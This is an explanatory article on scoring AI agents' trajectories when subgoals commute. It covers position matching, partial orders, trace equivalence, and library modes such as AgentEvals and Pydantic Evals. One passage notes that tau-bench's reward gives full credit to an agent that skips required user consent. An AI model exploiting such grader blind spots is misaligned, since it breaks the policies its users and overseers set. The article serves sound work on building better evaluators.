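# Order-invariant and state-based matching for tasks with commutative subgoals

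## Why matching a single demonstration fails when steps can be reordered

Order-invariant matching and state-based matching are two ways of judging an AI agent's work on a task when some steps can come in any order. An agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by acting in an environment such as a website, a phone or a database. Developers often judge an agent by comparing what it did with a recording of someone doing the task correctly. The recording shows only one order of the steps, so where other orders work just as well, a plain comparison marks correct work as wrong. If the same comparison supplies the reward in training, the agent learns to avoid correct behaviour.

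### Agents, trajectories and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. At each moment the environment is in some state, such as the contents of a shopping cart and the page on the screen. The agent takes an action, such as a click or a call to a software tool, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent often receives only a partial view of the state, called an observation, such as a screenshot. It therefore chooses its next action based on the instruction, the current observation, and its past observations and actions. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms to define the problem for agents that operate graphical interfaces.

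A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions an agent produces while working on a task. A reference trajectory, or demonstration, is a recorded correct trajectory that evaluators compare with the agent's. A subgoal is a condition the agent must bring about on the way to completing the task.

An outcome reward depends only on how the task ended. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A step reward comes during the trajectory, after single actions or groups of actions.

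Users care about the outcome, but one reason to compare agents with demonstrations is that outcome rewards carry little information about long tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing credit among an agent's actions, puts agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns. If the only reward comes at the end, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Step rewards give a denser and more immediate signal (*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025), and a demonstration can readily provide them. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, splits an expert solution into steps, so that a ten-step solution yields nine partial solutions, and rewards the model at each one for how similar its next step is to the expert's.

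The other reason is that matching against a recording takes less time and work. In the usual offline test of a phone agent, as described in *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator shows the agent a recorded screenshot, asks for the next action and checks it against the recorded one. No app has to run, the result is reproducible, and people without programming skills can record new tasks. Testing in live apps takes about five times as long, and the success checks for the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld, a live benchmark, run to 17,458 lines of code. The same comparison can also serve as a training reward. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the agent one point for picking the recorded type of action and another if the details match, for instance if a click lands inside the recorded button.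 They use the same two criteria to evaluate agents.

### A shopping task and its three trajectories

Suppose a shopping agent must put a notebook in the cart (N), put pens in the cart (P), set a new delivery address (A) and place the order (O). The shop has an old default address on file, and placing the order empties the cart. The demonstrator happened to do these steps in the sequence N, P, A, O.

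The simplest comparison is position-by-position matching. The score is the number of positions at which the agent's action matches the reference action, divided by the length of the reference.

| Trajectory | What the customer gets | Agreement with N P A O | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| N P A O (reference) | Notebook and pens at the new address | All four positions | 4/4 |
| P A N O | Notebook and pens at the new address | O in position 4 | 1/4 |
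| N O P A | Only the notebook, at the old address | N in position 1 | 1/4 |

The sequences P A N O and N O P A both score 1/4, even though P A N O does everything the customer asked. N O P A places the order too early, so the pens stay in the cart and the new address comes too late to apply to the order.

The evaluator needs a pass mark to turn the score into a verdict. A pass mark of 4/4 rejects P A N O even though it is valid (a false negative), and lowering the mark to 1/4 also accepts N O P A, which is invalid (a false positive). No pass mark accepts P A N O and rejects N O P A. An invalid trajectory can even score higher than a valid one. N P O A sends both items to the old address, but it matches the reference in two positions and scores 2/4, while P A N O scores 1/4.

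### How the error grows with the number of free steps

In the shopping task N, P and A commute, meaning roughly that swapping them doesn't change the resulting state. They can come in any of 3! = 6 orders before O. In general, n freely ordered subgoals have n! valid orders. An agent that always does the task correctly, and picks among the valid orders with equal probability, repeats the reference with probability 1/n!, which is 1/6 for three subgoals and 1/120 for five.

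Partial credit for steps in their reference positions only partly solves this problem. When n free subgoals are completed in random order, on average one lands in its reference position, however large n is. If a final step such as O always comes last, the perfect agent's average score is 2/(n + 1), which is one half for three free subgoals and one third for five. The score falls as the task gets longer, even though the agent makes no mistakes.

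In offline tests of the kind Im and colleagues describe, the evaluator moves on to the next recorded screen after each answer, whatever the agent chose. The same perfect agent picks N on the first screen with probability 1/3. On the second, with the notebook already in the cart, it picks P with probability 1/2. After that only A and then O remain, so it matches both. Its average step score is (1/3 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4, or about 71%. The chance of matching every screen, which counts as completing the task, is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 × 1 = 1/6, as before.

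Yang and colleagues call the missing 29% the off-demo validity mass, which is the probability the agent assigns to valid actions that the demonstrator did not take. They call a reward partially verifiable when a match with the demonstrated action proves the agent's action valid, but a mismatch leaves its validity unknown. Their lower bound on the agent's real success rate depends on the sum of the offline score and this mass, but an evaluator with a single demonstration can compute only the offline score. The bound also assumes that the agent stays in states that occur in the demonstrations. An agent that starts with the pens leaves those states at its first step, and no recorded action exists for a cart that holds only pens. *PRO-CUA* (2026) notes the same gap for states reached in failed trajectories, where a reward built on reference actions has no reference to compare with the agent's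 action.

Matching against a single demonstration can also underestimate success outside toy examples. Im and colleagues counted the valid actions at each step of 508 phone tasks and found an average of 2.95. When they ran one agent on tasks from AndroidWorld, human judges put its success rate at 32.27%, while matching against a single recorded path gave 16.18%, about half. Also accepting the alternative valid actions that annotators had listed for each step raised the figure to 33.97%, slightly above the human judges' figure. These results cover every kind of valid alternative, not only reordering, so they only set an upper limit on what correcting for order alone could recover. According to *DynSTEER* (2026), existing evaluators of agent trajectories still rely predominantly on a single reference path.

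### What a false negative does in training

A false negative during training changes the agent, whereas one during evaluation only makes the score misleading, and someone who reads the trajectory can correct the verdict.

In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives an advantage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) write the advantage of attempt i as (rᵢ − μ)/σ, where rᵢ is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

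Suppose a group contains four attempts at the shopping task: N P A O, P A N O, A N P O and N O P A. A correct reward is 1, 1, 1, 0, which gives each of the three valid attempts an advantage of +0.58 and the failure −1.73. Rewarding only an exact match with the reference, N P A O, gives 1, 0, 0, 0. N P A O then gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so training penalizes two correct trajectories as much as the failed one. Partial credit by position gives scores of 1, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, but the advantages are the same after division by σ.

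With more free subgoals, the learning signal mostly disappears. If no attempt in a group repeats the reference order, exact matching gives every attempt zero and the agent has nothing to learn from. With five free subgoals and groups of eight attempts, the perfect agent described above would produce the reference order in only about 6.5% of groups. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the rate of false positives among incorrect responses and ρ⁻ is the rate of false negatives among correct ones. For this agent with three free subgoals, exact matching has ρ⁺ = 0 and ρ⁻ = 5/6, which leaves one sixth of the signal.

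Training may still succeed, because exact matching rejects the same orders every time and a model can learn to avoid them. Egashira and colleagues tested this kind of systematic error on arithmetic problems, using a checker that wrongly rejected correct answers in a certain format. The models first unlearned the format, which delayed their progress, then improved normally and ended at about the same accuracy as models trained with a correct checker. When the checker instead systematically accepted wrong answers, accuracy stalled below the normal level or collapsed, depending on what triggered the false positives.

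The arithmetic models could avoid false negatives simply by dropping one format, but an agent can avoid order-based ones only by guessing the demonstrator's order. If demonstrators always follow the order of the instruction, the agent can learn that habit and will still do the task correctly, if rigidly. If they put pens first in one recording and the address first in the next, for no reason visible in the task, the agent has no habit to learn and keeps being penalized for correct work. Yang and colleagues warn that treating every mismatch as a failure makes the policy overfit the demonstrator's particular choice, so they reduce the weight of negative updates where a mismatch is a poor sign of error.

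### Other reasons for several valid paths

Reordering is only one reason a correct trajectory may differ from the reference, and fixes for it do not automatically cover the others. In a pure reordering, the agent takes the same steps with the same details in a different order. In *ABRA* (2026), a benchmark for radiology agents, the agent may review a scan's metadata before or after scrolling through the image slices. *EnvFactory* (2026) gives the example of independent tool calls that only read data.

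Two successful runs can also use different steps, so they would not match even if order were ignored. *SecAgent* (2026) describes phone tasks in which the agent can submit a search by tapping the search button or selecting a suggestion, and can reach a page by tapping a tag or swiping. Similarly, the shopping agent might add the notebook from a wish list instead of the product page.

Harmless extra steps also make position-by-position matching fail. If the agent looks at the empty cart before doing N P A O, every later action moves one place along and the score drops to 0/4. Recovering from errors also adds steps, such as removing a wrong notebook before adding the right one. *M^3-Bench* (2025) finds that real tool use includes calls with no fixed order among themselves and later calls that correct earlier mistakes.

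In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) object that demonstration-based rewards penalise valid alternatives, including reordered independent subgoals, commutative operations and functionally equivalent tools. They mainly criticise the reward from *ToolRL* (2025). But that reward ignores position and pairs the agent's calls with the reference calls in whichever way gives the highest total. Reordering calls within the list it compares therefore doesn't lower the reward, but using an equivalent tool with a different name does.

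### Two families of remedy

One group of remedies still compares actions but specifies which orders are valid. For the shopping task, it is enough to require that N, P and A each come before O. This rule allows six of the 24 possible orders, including P A N O, and excludes N O P A. Writing down constraints scales far better than recording every path. For the AndroidWorld tasks, Im and colleagues estimate that recording all valid trajectories would mean stepping through about 6,533 app pages, against 991 for one trajectory per task. The difficult part is then finding the right constraints, because a missing one lets failures pass and an unnecessary one produces false negatives again.

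The other family compares states instead of actions. After P A N O, the shop holds the same order as after the reference, with the same items and address, so the states match. After N O P A, the pens are still in the cart and the notebook is on its way to the old address. Anthropic found that checking for tool calls in a fixed order made tests too brittle, and advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also recommends outcome-based checks for complex tasks. However, the evaluator must be able to inspect the state, and some necessary steps don't change it. Looking up a price before answering, for example, leaves the database unchanged, so comparing states can't show whether the agent skipped the lookup. *EnvFactory* therefore rewards a weighted sum of the match with the reference calls and the equivalence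 of the final database states, minus a penalty for needlessly long sequences.

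## When subgoals commute, and how a partial order describes the valid orders

The rule that N, P and A must each come before O was easy to write because shopping carts are familiar. For less familiar tasks, an evaluator needs a test for whether two steps can be swapped and a compact way to write all the valid orders. Both come from the older fields of AI planning, which computes sequences of actions that reach a goal, and concurrency theory, which studies programs whose parts run at the same time.

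### Commutation in a state

Two steps a and b commute in a state s if the agent can carry them out in either order from s and reaches the same state both ways. The definition refers to a particular state because the same two steps may commute in one state but not in another.

To make this checkable, planning researchers describe a state as a list of variables, each with a value. In *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning*, Islam, Noor and colleagues (2026) call a variable with a particular value a fact, such as "the delivery address is the new one". An action has a precondition, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and an effect, the facts it makes true. All other variables keep their values.

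A sufficient condition for two actions to commute in s is that the agent can take either one in s and neither removes a fact that the other needs or produces. The second action is still possible because the first has removed nothing it needs, and the final state is the same in either order because neither action overwrites the other's effect. N and P meet the condition if the shop records each product in the cart separately. N and O don't, because placing the order empties the cart, removing the notebook that N put there.

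Some pairs of subgoals commute without meeting the condition. Suppose the customer uses a $20 gift card to pay separately for the notebook, which costs $8, and the pens, which cost $5. Each purchase overwrites the balance, so the condition fails, but both orders leave $7 on the card. An evaluator who applied the condition mechanically would require one order unnecessarily and produce false negatives.

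With only $10 on the card, the same purchases no longer commute. Buying the notebook first leaves $2, buying the pens first leaves $5, and either way the shop refuses the other purchase. When there are more than two steps, testing pairs in the starting state is not enough. If the card holds $20 and three items cost $8 each, any two purchases commute at the start, but the agent can't make all three.

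Whether subgoals commute can also depend on how the software works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, gives the agent a tool for exchanging items in a delivered order. The tool rejects an exchange if the chosen gift card can't cover the price difference, but it doesn't deduct the difference from the card. Exchanges on two different orders can therefore both succeed with a card that covers either difference but not both, even though they would conflict if the card worked like an ordinary gift card.

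The last seat on a flight causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent has to book Ann and Ben. If the airline refuses the second booking, the task fails in either order. If the airline puts the second passenger on a waiting list, both orders can be carried out, but they lead to different states because whoever is booked first gets the seat. With two seats left, the bookings commute as long as it doesn't matter who gets which seat.

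States can also differ in ways that don't matter to the task. A shop may store the cart as a list in order of insertion, so N then P gives "notebook, pens" and P then N gives "pens, notebook". The raw states differ, so strictly the steps don't commute, although the customer gets the same things. The same problem arises in *DissProve* (2026), which verifies protocols for computers that exchange messages, because the message history always records the order in which messages are handled. *DissProve* counts two messages as independent if handling them in either order leads to equivalent states, even though the histories differ.

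An evaluator can ignore the order of items in a cart by comparing carts as unordered collections or by sorting them first. Yao and colleagues' exchange tool stores item numbers in sorted order, so the order in which the agent lists them within a call doesn't affect the database. Sorting would be a mistake for a driver's list of stops or a queue of patients, where the order is part of the result.

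*Theory and Algorithms for Partial Order Based Reduction in Planning* (2011) distinguishes action pairs that commute in every state from pairs that commute in a given state, using a one-directional version of commutation. It aims to stop a planner from searching through equivalent orders. Requiring commutation in every state is stricter than necessary, and requiring it only in the given state lets the planner skip more orders. For an evaluator, a rule that ignores the state is easier to write, but in the gift card example it will be wrong for some balances, whether it treats the actions as commuting or not.

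### Orders that work and orders that the rules allow

Three claims about a pair of steps are easy to confuse: that the agent can carry them out in both orders, that both orders lead to the same state, and that the rules allow both orders. Steps commute when the first two claims hold, whether or not the rules allow both orders. The following pairs show that some of these claims can hold when others fail.

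| Steps | Both orders work | Same final state | Rules allow both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put notebook in cart; put pens in cart | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Book Ann; book Ben (one seat and a waiting list) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Change the address of an order; change its items (*τ-bench* retail policy) | No, only address first | No | No |
| Ask for consent; issue refund | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the retail policy in *τ-bench*, the agent can't modify or cancel a pending order after changing its items. If a user wants to change both the address and the items, the agent has to change the address first, even though the two changes look independent.

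Consent is different because asking for it leaves the database unchanged. The policy requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes before any action that updates the database. If the agent issues the refund before asking, the final database is the same as if the agent had asked first. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can miss such violations. The reward compares the final database with the expected one and checks the agent's messages for required information, so an agent can return an item without the user's confirmation and still receive full reward.

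Only what *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls write actions change the environment, so the final state doesn't show whether an agent looked up a policy before or after the decision it should have informed. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, uses a policy lookup before an authorisation as its example of when to require a strict order. When an agent looks up both the weather and the events in a city, LangChain recommends a comparison that ignores order.

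How often order matters in its own right depends on the domain. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) analysed the customer-service policies in τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*. Ordered workflows account for 54.0% of the requirements in telecom, where the agent has to diagnose a fault, instruct the customer and verify the repair, but only 4.7% in airline and 3.6% in retail. Order still matters in retail, because nearly all the requirements concern procedure, and a prerequisite such as confirmation has to precede the change it authorises. An evaluator can often check such a prerequisite at the moment of the change, whereas an ordered workflow also constrains earlier steps.

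Kang and colleagues also measured how much an outcome test misses. Two of them wrote a checklist for telecom tasks that covers identification, diagnosis before intervention, consent, the order of corrections and final verification. In runs that passed the outcome test, a GPT-5.4 agent without extra guidance met 86.4% of the applicable checks, but only 35.4% of these runs met all of them. Some failed checks were omissions rather than ordering errors, so at most 64.6% of these runs had an ordering error.

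Elkoussy and Perez (2026) argue in *AgentLTL* that in safety-critical settings the procedure is part of correctness. A medical triage agent that skips a required check for contraindications is wrong even if its recommendation is right. They write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events and whether they eventually happen. One example rule requires every search to be eventually followed by a citation.

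Another way to express a rule about order is to add the missing fact to the state. If asking for consent produces the fact "the customer has agreed", and the refund needs that fact, the refund can no longer come before the consent request in the model. Katz, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Some Orders Are Important*, name missing preconditions as one reason a user may care about an order that the planner treats as unconstrained. Another reason is a preference that the model leaves out, such as wanting a rover to sample soil before rock.

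Their solution lets the user name the actions whose relative order matters. Two plans are equivalent if they contain each action the same number of times and the named actions appear in the same order. In their small example, a must precede b, and c is independent of both, so the valid plans are a b c, a c b and c a b. All three reach the same state. If the user names b and c, then a c b and c a b are equivalent because c precedes b in both, while a b c remains separate. Reorderings can make up a very large share of all solutions. In one planning competition task, counting equivalent plans as one reduced about four million plans to eight.

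### Partial orders and progress states

A partial order compactly records which orders are valid. It consists of constraints of the form x ≺ y, meaning that step x must come before step y. No step may precede itself, and if x ≺ y and y ≺ z, then x ≺ z, so the constraints cannot form a cycle. A pair of steps with no constraint in either direction is free, so either step may come first. A linear extension, which planning researchers also call a linearisation, is a complete ordering of the steps that respects every constraint.

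The partial order for the shopping task is N ≺ O, P ≺ O and A ≺ O. Its linear extensions are the six valid orders: N P A O, N A P O, P N A O, P A N O, A N P O and A P N O.

Islam and colleagues give three reasons why one step must precede another, and all of them can occur in the shop:

- The earlier step produces a fact that the later one needs. If O means placing an order for both items to the new address, it needs the facts that N, P and A produce.
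- The later step would remove a fact that the earlier one needs. If the customer also wants a note of the old address, the agent must copy it before A overwrites it.
- The earlier step would remove a fact that the later one produces for another step. If the cart still holds last week's items, the agent must empty it before N, or it would also remove the notebook that O needs.

A planner that has a model of every precondition and effect can start with one valid sequence and drop the ordering constraints that the model doesn't require, a procedure called deordering. The sequence N P A O orders all six pairs of steps, and deordering keeps only the three pairs that include O. The share of unordered pairs, which planning researchers call flex, rises from 0 to 3/6. But if the model omits the fact that a refund needs consent, deordering removes that constraint too. Without a model, the constraints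 have to come from people or recorded trajectories.

As the agent works, the partial order determines which steps are valid next. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier as the steps not yet done whose prerequisites are all done. The shopping task starts with N, P and A in the frontier. After P, the frontier is N and A, and O enters it only when N, P and A are all done. A complete trajectory is a linear extension exactly when every step was in the frontier at the moment the agent took it. N O P A is not a linear extension, because the agent took O before P and A were done.

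A progress state is the set of steps completed at some point in a valid order, so it contains all the prerequisites of every step in it. In the shopping task, any subset of N, P and A is a progress state, which gives eight, and completing O after all three gives a ninth. The other seven of the 16 subsets, such as N and O without P and A, can't occur in a valid order. The reference N P A O passes through only five of the nine progress states. One of the four it misses is the state in which the cart holds only pens, for which the evaluator had no recorded action.

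There are often far fewer progress states than valid orders. With n free subgoals and one final step, there are 2ⁿ + 1 progress states and n! orders. Ten free subgoals give 1,025 states and 3,628,800 orders, so tracking what the agent has completed takes much less work than listing every valid trajectory.

### Counting the valid orders and checking one

Counting linear extensions is easy when the partial order forms a tree, with one final step and exactly one immediate successor for every other step. The subtree of a step consists of that step and every step that must come before it. For n steps, the number of valid orders is n! divided by the product of the subtree sizes. In the shopping task, the subtree of O has size 4 and the others have size 1, so the count is 4!/4 = 6.

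The formula works because an order is valid exactly when each step comes last within its own subtree. In a random order, a step whose subtree has size k comes last there with probability 1/k, and in a tree these events are independent. If the agent also had to log in before changing the address, there would be five steps, with subtree sizes of 5 for O, 2 for A and 1 for each of the others, giving 120/10 = 12 valid orders.

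Many tasks don't form a tree. In a cloud-computing example from Li and colleagues, the agent creates a private network and then, in either order, a switch and a security group. It must create the group before authorising access through it, and it can start the machines only after creating the switch and authorising access. The network has two immediate successors, so the tree formula doesn't apply, but the valid orders are still easy to count by hand. The network comes first, the machines come last, and the switch can go in any of three places around the other two steps, which gives 3 valid orders out of 120.

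No efficient method is known for exactly counting the linear extensions of large partial orders of arbitrary shape. Brightwell and Winkler proved in 1991 that this problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a computer can individually check quickly, such as counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula. An exact method whose running time grew polynomially with the number of steps would solve all these counting problems efficiently, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

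An evaluator rarely needs to count the valid orders to score an agent, because it only has to check whether one trajectory is valid. It records each step's position, then compares two positions for each constraint. With n steps there are at most n(n − 1)/2 constraints, so 20 steps need at most 190 comparisons, even though 20 unconstrained steps have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. The trajectory P A N O passes because P, A and N, at positions 1, 2 and 3, all come before O at 4. N O P A fails two of the three constraints because P and A, at positions 3 and 4, come after O at 2.

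The evaluator can also check the sequence while the agent is still working. Kang and colleagues call a partial sequence valid if some continuation would complete it correctly, and they point out that no later step can repair an invalid one. For example, N O is already invalid, and asking for consent after the refund can't make the refund compliant.

Li and colleagues use the frontier to avoid the counting problem in their statistical model. Averaging over all linear extensions would take too much computation, so they treat a trajectory as a series of choices from the frontier and multiply the probabilities of those choices. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the number of steps.

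These checks assume that the evaluator can tell which of the agent's actions completes which step. This is trivial with four different steps, but harder when the agent repeats an action or substitutes an equivalent one.

### Trace equivalence

Trace theory, which Antoni Mazurkiewicz introduced in the 1970s, starts from sequences and allowed swaps instead of a list of constraints. In this theory, a trace is a class of equivalent sequences, whereas in writing about agents the word usually means a single trajectory.

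As *Resourceful Traces for Commuting Processes* (2025) sets out, the theory begins with a dependency relation, which lists the pairs of actions that might interfere with each other, for example because both write to the same place in memory. Every action also depends on itself, and all other pairs are independent. Two sequences are equivalent if repeated swaps of neighbouring independent actions turn one into the other.

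In the shopping task, O depends on N, P and A, which are independent of one another. Swapping N and P turns N P A O into P N A O, and then swapping N and A gives P A N O, so N P A O and P A N O are equivalent. N O P A is not equivalent to them, because reaching it from N P A O would require moving O ahead of A and P, which O depends on.

Two sequences are equivalent exactly when, for every dependent pair of actions, deleting all other actions from both leaves the same sequence. This deletion is called projection onto the pair, and it lets an evaluator check equivalence without searching for a series of swaps.

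| Dependent pair | N P A O (reference) | P A N O | N O P A |
|---|---|---|---|
| N and O | N O | N O | N O |
| P and O | P O | P O | O P |
| A and O | A O | A O | O A |

P A N O matches the reference in every row, and N O P A differs in two. Because each action depends on itself, equivalent sequences must also contain each action the same number of times. If the reference adds two notebooks, a trajectory that adds only one fails, because its projection onto N is "N" instead of "N N". Katz and colleagues also use an equivalence based on projection, but they project onto one set of actions that the user chooses.

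*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) defines a trace as a partial order whose elements are labelled with action names, and uses the correspondence between traces and classes of sequences. Given a reference trajectory and a dependency relation, an evaluator can keep the reference's order for dependent actions and impose no other ordering. For the shopping task, this again gives N ≺ O, P ≺ O and A ≺ O.

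The dependency relation usually doesn't change with the state, so the gift card remains a problem. If the evaluator lists the two purchases as dependent, it rejects a harmless reordering when the balance is ample, but if it lists them as independent, it accepts reorderings that may not work when the balance is low. Including an action's details in its name solves part of the problem. *DissProve* notes that two message handlers that sometimes interfere are still independent when they run on different participants, which share no memory. Similarly, two changes to the same customer order may conflict, while changes to different customer orders don't.

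If the dependency relation is correct, equivalent sequences lead to the same final state. Sequences that are not equivalent can also reach the same state, as when an agent adds the notebook, removes it and adds it again. Trace equivalence therefore removes false negatives caused by reordering, but not those caused by extra or different steps.

### What one partial order cannot express

A partial order requires every step it contains, so it can't express a choice between steps. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Minecraft-based game where an agent must build a bridge. The agent can gather wood and iron and then use a factory to make an iron bridge, or gather wood and grass and then use a toolshed to make a rope bridge. A partial order with all five steps would make the agent gather everything and use both buildings.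 Describing the choice takes two partial orders, one for each bridge, and each has two linear extensions. The paper uses such sets of partial orders to build rewards.

Prerequisites can also be alternatives. The retail agent in *τ-bench* must identify the customer before doing anything else, either by email address or by name and postcode. If the partial order places both lookups before a refund, it rejects an agent that used only the email lookup. Leaving both out would allow a refund without identification.

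A partial order also cannot describe groups of steps that can swap only as whole blocks. Suppose the customer wants the notebook sent home and the pens sent to the office, as two separate orders from the same cart. The agent can add the notebook and place the home order (N H), then add the pens and place the office order (P F). It can also do the second pair first, so N H P F and P F N H are both valid. But N P H F is not, because both items go into the first order and the cart is empty for the second.

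No partial order accepts exactly the two sequences N H P F and P F N H. The only constraints that hold in both are N ≺ H and P ≺ F, but these allow six sequences, and in the other four both items are in the cart when the agent places the first order. Adding a constraint between the blocks, such as H ≺ P, rules out those four but also rejects P F N H.

Noor and Siddiqui (2024), in *Improving Execution Concurrency in Partial-Order Plans via Block-Substitution*, give an example of the same situation. In an 11-step plan, a lift takes two passengers from floor 2 to floor 3 and another from floor 1 to floor 2. An ordinary partial order leaves only 2 of the 55 pairs of steps unordered, because the lift has to be on the right floor for each step. Grouping each trip's steps into a block raises the number to 26, since the trips can happen in either order. The trips can't overlap if they use the same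 lift, but they can if a second lift makes one of them.

Islam and colleagues compared methods for loosening the order of steps, using 3,345 plans from 46 planning-competition domains. Methods that form blocks left a substantially larger share of pairs of steps unordered than methods that search for the smallest possible set of constraints on individual steps. These are formal planning problems, so the size of the gain may not carry over to agents that use websites or software tools.

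An evaluator can handle blocks by storing one partial order for each arrangement of the blocks and accepting a trajectory that satisfies at least one of these orders. This works for two blocks, but k blocks of at least two steps each need k! partial orders if every arrangement is valid and no two blocks may overlap. It is shorter to record the blocks explicitly, along with the constraints within each block, any constraints between blocks, and a rule that no outside step may come between the steps of a block.

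## Scores that ignore or relax order

An evaluator with one reference trajectory and no list of constraints can still improve on position-by-position matching, either by checking which calls the agent made and ignoring their order, or by measuring how much of the reference order the agent kept. Many evaluation libraries and benchmarks offer such scores because they need only the reference trajectory. However, on the shopping task they give P A N O, which does what the customer asked, the same score as N O P A, which places the order too early.

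### Comparing calls without their order

Set match treats each trajectory as a set of calls. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made. Their harmonic mean, F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only when both are high. P A N O and N O P A contain the same four calls as the reference, so each has a precision and recall of 4/4 and an F1 of 1.

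A set records each call once, however often the agent made it. If the customer wants two notebooks, the reference becomes N N P A O, but an agent that adds only one still matches the reference's set of calls. A multiset also records how often each call occurs. The overlap is then the sum, over all distinct calls, of the smaller of the call's counts in the two trajectories, and F1 is twice the overlap divided by the trajectories' combined length. The agent that adds one notebook has an overlap of 4, a recall of 4/5 and an F1 of 8/9, or 0.89.

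F1 gives missing calls and extra calls similar weight, although they can differ greatly in importance. An agent that looks at the cart twice and then does everything correctly makes six calls and scores 8/10, or 0.80, against the original reference. An agent that forgets the address makes three calls and scores 6/7, or 0.86. The failed run therefore scores higher than the successful one.

Superset match avoids this by requiring only that the agent made all the reference calls (a recall of 1). It accepts the agent that looked at the cart and rejects the one that forgot the address, but it accepts an agent that also buys a laptop. Subset match requires a precision of 1, so it rejects any call outside the reference. It rejects the agent that buys the laptop but accepts one that does nothing. Both accept N O P A because it has no missing or extra calls.

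The result also depends on what counts as the same call. In a real shop, N and P would probably be calls to the same tool with different products, so a score that compares only tool names can't distinguish a notebook and pens from two notebooks.

### Comparing calls in order, with gaps

A subsequence is what remains of a sequence after deleting some elements and keeping the rest in order. The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two trajectories is the longest sequence that is a subsequence of both. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives an in-order score. Extra calls don't lower this score. For example, looking at the cart before N P A O leaves it unchanged, but reduced the position-by-position score to 0/4.

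For P A N O the longest common subsequence is P A O, and for N O P A it is N P A, so both score 3/4. The score reflects how many calls must be moved to restore the reference order, which is one in each case. The position of N makes no difference to the customer, but the position of O determines what arrives and where. The reference alone doesn't show which move matters.

Some valid orders score even lower. The order A P N O reverses the three free steps, so its longest common subsequence with the reference has only two calls.

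| Trajectory | Valid | Multiset F1 | Superset match | In-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P A N O | Yes | 1 | Pass | 3/4 |
| A P N O | Yes | 1 | Pass | 2/4 |
| Two looks at the cart, then N P A O | Yes | 0.80 | Pass | 4/4 |
| N O P A | No | 1 | Pass | 3/4 |
| N P O | No | 0.86 | Fail | 3/4 |

The in-order score also falls as the number of free subgoals grows, but more slowly than the position-by-position score. With three free subgoals and a final step, the perfect agent from the first section averages 75% under in-order matching and 50% under position-by-position matching. With five free subgoals and a final step, the averages are 63% and 33%.

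### What evaluation libraries offer

LangChain's AgentEvals library has four matching modes, each of which returns pass or fail. Strict mode requires the same tool calls in the same order but allows message wording to differ. Unordered mode requires the same calls in any order, and the subset and superset modes work as described above. Strict mode rejects both P A N O and N O P A, while the other three accept both.

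By default, AgentEvals matches two calls only if they use the same tool with identical arguments, so a weather lookup for "SF" doesn't match one for "San Francisco". Developers can make it ignore arguments, or supply their own comparison for a particular tool. PyPI's *AgentEvals* page suggests unordered mode for checking that an agent looked up company policy at some point before authorising money for a pizza party. But this mode would also pass an agent that authorised the money before looking up the policy.

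Pydantic Evals, a Python library, returns a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass/fail verdict. According to Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators*, its trajectory comparison uses only tool names and has three modes. Exact mode gives 1 for identical sequences and 0 otherwise, and any-order mode gives the multiset F1. In-order mode, the default, gives an F1 based on the longest common subsequence. Precision is the length of that subsequence divided by the agent's number of calls, and recall is its length divided by the reference's number of calls. If the reference is a b c and the agent calls a x b, the longest common subsequence is a b, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3.

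Pydantic recommends in-order mode for a shipping agent that must validate, enrich and submit a request in that order but may make some extra calls. A wrong order lowers the score but doesn't rule out a pass. An agent that enriches before validating scores 2/3, and so does an agent that follows the right order but makes three extra successful calls, so any pass mark that rejects the first agent also rejects the second. Failed calls don't count by default, so retrying after an error doesn't lower the score.

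Apple's evaluation framework, new in version 27 of its developer software Xcode, lets developers state which parts of the order matter. With *TrajectoryExpectation*, a developer can list calls that must follow a sequence, calls that may happen at any time and calls that must not happen. A single position in the sequence can also hold a group of calls that may happen in any order. For the shopping task, a developer would put N, P and A in such a group and O after it. This accepts all six valid orders and rejects N O P A.

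Apple's *Create robust evaluations for agentic apps*, a presentation for developers, uses a book-search assistant as its example. The assistant must search before requesting a book's details, because the search returns the identifier that the second call needs. If the user doesn't want similar books, the developer can forbid the tool that finds them. A check on intent can accept the argument "uplifting" where the user asked for "something cheerful", so arguments don't have to match exactly. Apple's *ToolCallEvaluator* reports whether every expectation passed and what percentage did.

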